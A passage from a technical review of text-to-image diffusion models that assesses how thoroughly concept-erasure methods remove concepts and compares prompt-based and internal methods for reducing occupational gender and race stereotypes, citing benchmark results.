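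All seven methods pass the test that prompts the model with the concept's name, but their results differ widely on the other tests. An unfinished picture also gives the model information, since much of the layout exists after 10 steps. This information was available to every edited model, so the gap between 62.1% for UCE and 3.2% for gradient ascent reflects a difference between the models themselves. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing the underlying representation.

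The evidence for destruction is less clear. The original model draws these concepts recognisably about 78% of the time, but after gradient ascent the rate for concepts that should have survived was only 52.2%. A model that draws everything worse will also draw churches worse, so some of its resistance may come from general damage. Resistance to one test also didn't guarantee resistance to another. Task Vector did well in the table, but a model treated with it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

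### Looking for the concept in the activations

To test whether a model still represents a concept, researchers have to examine its activations, and the result depends on how powerful a probe they use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows this in image encoders rather than image generators. It applies LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe could use, to attributes of photographed faces. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a face with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure and at most 0.554 on new data. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so a researcher who used only linear probes would have wrongly reported the attribute as gone.

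A probe of this kind can find information that has no effect on the picture. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues also tested for effects. Their audit covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, they kept the 67 in which the original model drew the concept often enough and the erased model reliably failed to.

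For each concept they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original model's activations only, then used them to read both models, and gave each feature the score

A (1 − R)

A is the feature's average difference between cats and dogs in the original model, divided by the standard deviation. It measures how strongly and consistently the feature distinguishes the two. R is the share of the average difference that remains after erasure. If the average difference is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, A is 4. If erasure reduces the difference to 0.5, R is 0.25 and the score is 3. High-scoring features are therefore those that clearly distinguished the concept in the original model and that the edit weakened.

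The audit adds the original values of 30 such features to the erased model's activations, as in ordinary steering, and checks whether the concept returns in scenes not used to choose the features. The weights and prompts stay the same. As a control, Shi and colleagues assigned the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the detector found it significantly more often than in the control and the difference was at least 20 percentage points.

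By this standard, the erased concept recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations: 26 of 28 for objects and nudity, 5 of 19 for artistic styles, and 9 of 20 for copyrighted characters and logos. The table shows average detection rates under the better of two rules for choosing where in the U-Net to intervene. Without intervention, the erased models scored zero.

| Concepts | Original model | Erased, selected features | Erased, ordinary steering vector | Erased, random features |
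|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100% | 68% | 20% | 4% |
| Styles | 71% | 24% | 37% | 1% |
| Characters and logos | 94% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Nudity | 91% | 66% | 18% | 5% |

An ordinary steering vector brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the selected features mostly failed to recover, so the low figures do not show that erasure works better for styles. When an audit fails to recover a concept, it rules out recovery only for the directions, places and strengths tested.

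The high figures are probably also inflated. Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because they made some design choices after seeing test results, and the total of 40 counts a success under either of the two rules. They then fixed the procedure in advance and repeated it on new scenes with cats erased by UCE. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images with the selected features, compared with none with random features and 21 with the original model. That gain of 15 points would not have met their own threshold. Three people who judged a sample recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images with the selected features and 2 of 20 with random ones, so the effect is real in this case. In a small trial on FLUX.1 [schnell], the erased breed of dog appeared in 11 of 48 images with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones, which is weak evidence that the result extends to diffusion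 transformers.

It is also unclear how much of the recovered cat was still in the erased model. In an early version of the audit, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction while prompting for dogs, and cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, up from 2. The direction itself therefore carries an instruction to draw a cat, so recovery can't show that the erased model still connects the word "cat" with the animal. Recovery suggests that the later parts of the network can still turn such an instruction into a cat, though some failed attempts produced only fur.

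### Damage to other concepts

Most of the methods tested in EMMA harmed concepts similar to the erased one more than unrelated ones. With ESD, the success rate for similar objects fell from 94.5% to 74.6%, about three times the drop for unrelated objects. Erasing bicycles, for example, made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. The damage was greatest for art styles. The original model produced a recognisable similar style in 68.7% of images. After a painter's style was erased, that rate fell to 58.1% with MACE, 30.2% with UCE and 20.0% with ESD.

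*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) provides another benchmark for such effects. For example, it tests whether erasing "cat" also affects images of tigers and cheetahs. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that mapping every unwanted concept to the same generic one causes avoidable damage. Their method, AGE, chooses a replacement for each concept, which may partly explain why it did relatively little harm in the comparison of ten erased objects described earlier.

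Erasure can also move an attribute from one object to another. If a prompt asks for a red couch next to a vase and the model can no longer draw couches, the vase may turn red. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how often an attribute meant for the erased object appeared on a preserved one. After erasure with RECE, the attribute appeared on the erased object about 24% of the time and on the preserved one about 57% of the time. The rate for preserved objects was above 50% with every method, significantly higher than in the original model.

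Image quality is harder to assess. Wei and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a set of real photographs. Lower values count as better. The distance rose from 97.0 to 109.5 after UCE erased brand logos, but fell from 111.1 to 86.4 after ESD erased art styles. Images that have lost their painterly style look more like photographs, which lowers the distance, so ESD probably didn't improve the pictures. Kumar and colleagues describe a more general trade-off for closed-form edits, in which weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones degrade the image.

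EMMA also checks whether pictures of "a person" move closer to pictures of men or of white people. In Wei and colleagues' results, ESD raised the gender score in all five groups of concepts, from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, while the ethnicity scores stayed the same or fell. These results support their claim that ESD consistently amplified gender bias, but not their claim that it did the same for ethnic bias.

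### Concepts that return after further training

Owners of open models often fine-tune them, so it matters whether an erasure survives this. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested six erasure methods on several kinds of concept and several diffusion models, and found that concepts returned with high fidelity after only light fine-tuning. According to its theoretical analysis, the restored weights stay close to the original ones, so much of the representation probably remained intact after erasure.

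Image models learn new concepts quickly, as textual inversion shows, so the quick return of an erased concept doesn't by itself prove that some of it remained in the model. Its return is evidence of leftover knowledge only to the extent that it happens faster than a model without that knowledge could learn the concept from scratch.

### Erasure as one safeguard among several

Defenders of erasure can accept most of these results, because they don't need erasure to be complete. Kim and Qi present it as a proactive measure, unlike watermarks and forensic tracking, which help only after a harmful image exists. Weng and colleagues argue that outsiders rarely have full access to a model's weights, and their recovery rates for one kind of input were much lower without that access.

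Partial erasure can also be useful with other measures. In M-ErasureBench, UCE lowered the rate at which a named object appeared from 96.1% to 18.5%. Suppose a separate filter catches nine out of ten unwanted pictures. An unwanted picture would then reach the user in 9.6% of requests with the filter alone and 1.9% with both measures, assuming that the two fail independently. But the filter may also fail to recognise an unusual depiction that gets past the erasure, which would make the benefit smaller.

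Weng and colleagues propose such an additional layer. During generation, it uses attention maps to find the region where the erased object is forming and replaces that region with noise. In their hardest test, it reduced the rate of recovered objects from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

The argument works best for a company that keeps its weights secret and runs every request on its own computers. With an open model, users can leave out the filter and the extra layer, fine-tune the weights or download the original version. Erasure then mainly protects people who don't want the content and might otherwise get it by accident. That is a worthwhile aim, but it should be tested by how often ordinary prompts produce the content, not by whether a determined person can recover it. Lu and colleagues write that erasure methods are "not a complete solution" and need oversight.

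### What would justify the word "removed"

A test of erasure can't reasonably require that the model never produce the concept. A model that can draw wheels, frames and handlebars may be able to assemble a bicycle from a detailed description, even if its training data contained no bicycles. The boundaries of a concept are also unclear. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase related styles, such as Edvard Munch's.

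A fairer test would compare the erased model with one of the same design whose training data never included the concept. The concept would count as removed if the erased model were no more likely than the other to draw it from descriptions, complete a partial picture of it, respond to steering or relearn it from a few examples. Lu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues compared their erased models only with the original. Retraining a large image model for every concept would be far too expensive, as Wei and colleagues note, but researchers could retrain a small one and find out which cheaper tests best predict the result of this comparison.

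People would also need to check the detectors, and the tests would need enough images to support the claim. If a concept appears in none of 1,000 independent images, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to prompts like those tested. A developer who has tested only prompts that name the concept can accurately report that the model rarely draws it in response to such prompts, and should also report what happened to similar concepts.

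## Reducing occupational stereotypes with prompts and with internal edits

Correcting a stereotype is harder than erasing a concept, because the concept should appear in a different share of the images rather than disappear. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify a gender or ethnicity, yet almost every picture of a doctor will suggest both. Researchers have tried to balance the results by rewriting the prompt, changing the guidance, editing the weights and steering the activations, so this task can be used to compare external and internal methods of control.

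### Choosing a target

Bias is the distance between a model's output and a target, and several targets are reasonable. A model could draw men and women equally often, match the real shares in each job, or follow shares chosen by the user. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, give the example of "pastor", where equal shares would mean 50% men but about 80% of real pastors are men. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, criticizes earlier studies for assuming without question that equal shares are desirable. *FairGen* (2025) lets users set any target.

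Which occupation looks more biased can depend on whether images are compared with equal shares of men and women or with the actual workforce. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in 2% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pictures of pilots and 55% of its pictures of teachers. Compared with equal shares, pilots are off by 48 percentage points and teachers by 5. But women make up 9% of US pilots and 74% of US teachers, so compared with the workforce, pilots are off by 7 points and teachers by 19.

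By either standard, these models draw too many men overall. The share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Averages over many jobs can also hide stereotypes, because a model that drew only male firefighters and only female nurses would average 50% men.

### Measuring the result

Measured bias depends heavily on the wording of the test prompt. *Debias Anything* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the share of women among doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranged from 4% to 58% across four neutral prompt templates. A study that used only one of these templates could have found severe bias or almost none.

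Automatic classifiers add errors when measuring gender bias. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people label 6,000 images from three models. People couldn't determine a gender in 12.48% of the images, for example because the picture showed several people or nobody. CLIP labels such images anyway, and its error in estimating a model's bias, measured against the human result, was about seven times that of FairFace, a classifier trained on faces. A version of CLIP meant to skip unclear images discarded 80.9% of the clear ones and overestimated one model's bias by 26.95%.

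CLIP does much better on clear faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 faces from FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. CLIP and FairFace identified the intended gender more than 99% of the time and the intended race about 95% of the time. DeepFace, the classifier Gupta and Brown used, was correct 92.7% of the time for gender and 87.7% for race. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that CLIP classified race poorly, so measurements of race are less certain than those of gender.

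Classifier errors can make a biased model look fairer. If a classifier mislabels 7% of men and 7% of women, a model that draws only men will seem to draw 7% women, while a model that draws equal numbers of each will still seem balanced.

### Changing the words

The most direct way to reduce a stereotype is to state the missing attribute in the prompt. Shin and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Adobe's Firefly by adding modifiers to 16 base prompts, choosing modifiers that went against each model's usual output. The prompt "Monk who is black" produced a Black monk in 0 of 50 images from Stable Diffusion, 3 of 53 from DALL-E 3 and 26 of 52 from Firefly.

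Putting the modifier first usually helped. Shin and colleagues measured how far the results were from the requested attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the modifier to the front reduced this distance from 0.65 to 0.26 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.56 to 0.36 for Firefly, but only from 0.51 to 0.41 for DALL-E 3. Shin and colleagues used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, which expanded the prompts and sometimes emphasised the background so much that the person was hard to make out. The samples are small, and they labelled the images themselves.

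Because a modifier controls only one picture and not the proportions across many, Peinl had four language models analyse each request for likely biases and write up to four different prompts for it. The study used 41 requests and three image models: FLUX.1 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and a fast model based on SDXL. Each combination produced four images, and three vision-language models counted the people in them. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 14 jobs. The last column gives the number of jobs for which none of the four images showed the less usual gender.

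| Source of the prompts | Men | Non-white people | Jobs with one gender missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's original prompt | 61.0% | 25.4% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 53.4% | 56.9% | 1 |
| Claude | 55.9% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Llama | 54.1% | 47.5% | 7 |
| Mistral | 50.9% | 56.1% | 2 |

Llama's overall share of men looks as good as Claude's, but for half of the jobs, its prompts still led to images of only one gender. Prompts from Llama and Mistral often called only for "diverse" people, which means little in a picture of one person. For doctors, every language model except Mistral wrote two prompts for men and two for women. That split fits Germany, where women have made up more than half of doctors since 2022. But four images are too few to match the gender split in a job such as professional firefighting, where women make up less than 3% of the workforce in Germany.

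Rewriting worked best on short, vague prompts and often damaged detailed ones. One language model removed the gun from a prompt for a soldier with a gun. Some replaced a single person with a diverse group. Mistral made three of four kings of England female, a milder form of the error behind Gemini's suspension. Peinl suggests instructing the language model not to change detailed prompts, but didn't test this.

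General instructions to be fair can also backfire. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found that such instructions reduced bias in videos of jobs associated with men, but strengthened the association of nurses and elementary school teachers with women.

### Changing the guidance

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, left the prompt alone and added a term to the guidance formula:

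ε̂ = ε̂(∅) + w [ε̂(doctor) − ε̂(∅)] + γ

In its simplest form, the new term is

γ = s [ε̂(female person) − ε̂(male person)]

where s sets its strength. If the two predictions for one number are 0.4 and 0.3 and s is 5, the guided prediction rises by 0.5. For a randomly chosen half of the images, the method swaps "female" and "male". A user who wants 70% women only has to change the probability of the swap. In a product, a lookup table could list the jobs that need correction.

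Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 jobs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then repeated the run with the same seeds and the new term. They classified the faces with FairFace and counted a result as fair if 46% to 54% of the faces were women's. The typical result for both mostly male and mostly female jobs was outside this range without the new term and inside it with the term, although some jobs still missed it. "Dishwasher" was difficult partly because the word also means a machine. Instructions to depict non-binary people gave unreliable results.

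The composition of each picture stayed largely the same, whereas a reworded prompt can change the whole scene. However, the two extra predictions at every step roughly double the computation.

### Editing the weights

Gandikota and colleagues applied UCE, the closed-form editing method described earlier, to 35 professions in Stable Diffusion. UCE mixes some of "male" or "female" into each profession and adjusts the amounts in rounds until the share of women in the generated images is within 5 percentage points of the target. For example, if the share of women among doctors rises from 11% to 30% in one round, the next correction is smaller because the remaining gap is smaller.

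For the final test, Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images per job and classified them with CLIP. They measured the deviation from equal shares as

Δ = |0.5 − p| / 0.5

where p is the share of one gender. A value of 0 means equal shares and 1 means only one gender. The table compares UCE with its predecessor TIME on the same model and jobs.

| Job | Unedited | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
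| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Physician | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Average of all jobs | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

UCE changed the split for doctors from about 89:11 to 60:40. For physicians, the split changed only from 81:19 to 71:29, even though the two words are near-synonyms and both were on the list. The split for counselors went from almost balanced to clearly unbalanced. When Gandikota and colleagues gave TIME a list of concepts to preserve, its average fell to 0.31, so protecting other jobs accounts for much of UCE's advantage.

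The average of 0.22 means that jobs were 11 points off target on average, although the method should have continued until every job was within 5 points. Perhaps each round used too few test images, or later edits disturbed jobs that were already finished. Results for individual jobs also varied between edits. When the same edit also erased 100 artists and moderated nudity, the average rose to 0.27, but the deviation for doctors fell to 0.09.

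Gandikota and colleagues judged changes in race only by eye, because they considered automatic classification too unreliable. They also found that words other than the occupation carry their own biases. Men appeared in 50% of the unedited model's images of "person" but 88% of its images of "successful person", so balancing "doctor" might not balance "successful doctor".

### Steering diffusion transformers

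In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted internal control to FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where image and text interact through joint attention. To find the layers that matter, they ran pairs of prompts such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" with the same seed. During the early steps, they copied one layer's image vectors from the second run into the first and measured how closely the new picture resembled the one from the second run. Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out in FLUX.1 [dev], as did six layers in Stable Diffusion 3. The measure compares whole pictures, so a layer could also score well by transferring a pose or background along with the gender.

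In FLUX.1's layer 18, image patches drew most strongly on the word that stated the gender or race. Around layer 54, attention spread information across the whole picture. These prompts stated the attribute, so the results don't directly explain what happens when a user writes only "doctor". For that case, Chen and colleagues followed the text vectors of neutral prompts through Stable Diffusion 3. The vectors soon became more similar to those of the stereotypical prompt than to those of its opposite. When the researchers later steered only the image vectors, the text vectors shifted back. So the unfinished picture influences how the network represents the prompt, although the text encoder may have contributed some of the original bias.

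FairFlow learns a steering vector for each selected layer by minimising

‖ĥ − h\*‖² + 0.2 ‖v̂ − v\*‖² + 0.01 ‖s‖²

Here s is the steering vector, ĥ and v̂ are the image vectors and the predicted direction after steering, and h\* and v\* are the same quantities for the prompt that states the attribute. The last term keeps s small so that it doesn't capture differences in lighting or background. When generating an image, FairFlow adds s to the image vectors during the early steps and restores their original lengths. The provider sets the proportions by choosing how often to apply each steering vector.

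Chen and colleagues used 30 jobs to find the layers and learn the vectors, and 100 other jobs for testing, with six images each. With two genders, their fairness score equals 1 − Δ, so higher is better. The table compares all methods on the same models and jobs, with DeepFace as the classifier. The last column gives an automatic quality score for the images in the gender test on Stable Diffusion 3.

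| Method | FLUX.1, gender | FLUX.1, race | SD 3, gender | SD 3, race | SD 3, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion (adapted) | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.484 |
| Weak Guidance (text embedding) | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.748 |
| FairImagen (text embedding) | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.719 |
| BiasNeuron (weights) | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
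| FairFlow (activations) | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.739 |

FairFlow's score of 0.600 is equivalent to a 70:30 split, but the true balance may be better. The low starting scores suggest that the researchers calculated the score separately for each job. If so, six images per job are too few to measure balance well, and even a model that picked each person's gender at random with equal odds would average only about 0.69.

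The choice of layers mattered less than one would expect from the tracing. In Stable Diffusion 3, steering randomly chosen layers achieved about two thirds of FairFlow's improvement, raising the gender score to 0.430 and the race score to 0.506. Training the vectors mattered more than choosing the layers, since vectors calculated by simple subtraction left the gender score at 0.090, slightly below the unaltered model's.

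### Comparing outside and inside control

The FairFlow tests come closest to directly comparing prompts with internal edits, because Chen and colleagues describe their version of Fair Diffusion as adding instructions to the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues instead tested Fair Diffusion as a guidance method. It is unclear what Chen and colleagues' version actually did, because it took six extra seconds per image, far longer than a few added words should take. It also lost much of its image quality on Stable Diffusion 3, while FairFlow lost very little.

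The other results come from different models, jobs and classifiers, so we can't use their numbers to rank the methods. UCE's average of 0.22 converts to a fairness score of 0.78, higher than FairFlow's 0.600. But UCE was tested on an older model that averaged 0.33 before editing, and Gandikota and colleagues used 250 images per job, so chance lowered the score much less. Even on the same model, results can depend on who runs the tests. *FairImagen* (2025) reports that its method beat all similar ones, but it did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests.

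The practical differences are clearer.

| | Prompt rewriting | Fair Diffusion | UCE | FairFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | a prompt field | the sampler and noise predictions | weights | activations |
| Cost per image | a language model call | two more predictions per step | none after the edit | 0.056 seconds |
| How to undo it | use the original prompt | leave out the new term | restore the old weights | leave out the vectors |
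| What a user could inspect | the rewritten prompt | the instructions | only the effects | only the effects |
| Jobs not on a list | works if the language model expects the bias | needs a new entry in the table | not measured | worked on 100 new jobs |

In Peinl's set-up, rewriting the prompt took about 20 seconds, on top of the 14 seconds needed to generate four images. Smaller language models were much faster but wrote worse prompts. Peinl didn't test a simpler baseline, a short program that inserts "male" or "female" at random when the user hasn't specified a gender. This would take almost no time and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

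FairFlow has the best evidence that it works on unlisted jobs, but an average over 100 jobs can hide failures for individual jobs. *DebFilter* (2026) reports that another internal method reduced bias for many occupations but left "secretary" and "receptionist" highly biased and made a few others worse.

Every method can go wrong when a user explicitly requests an attribute such as gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) notes that models debiased to draw more female doctors often do poorly when a user asks for a male one. Fair Diffusion's random choice could contradict such a request half the time unless the system first detects that the user has specified a gender. Chen and colleagues don't intend FairFlow for prompts that state an attribute, so a provider would need the same check.

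*EquiSteer* builds the check for a stated gender into the model. At the first denoising step, it measures how strongly the cross-attention output points in the "male" or "female" direction. If the result is above a threshold halfway between the averages for prompts that state a gender and prompts that don't, the method leaves the image alone. Otherwise, it removes any existing gender signal and adds one chosen at random. The check works on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and SANA, which all have cross-attention. FLUX.1 would need a different check, such as a language model used to determine from the prompt whether to switch FairFlow on.
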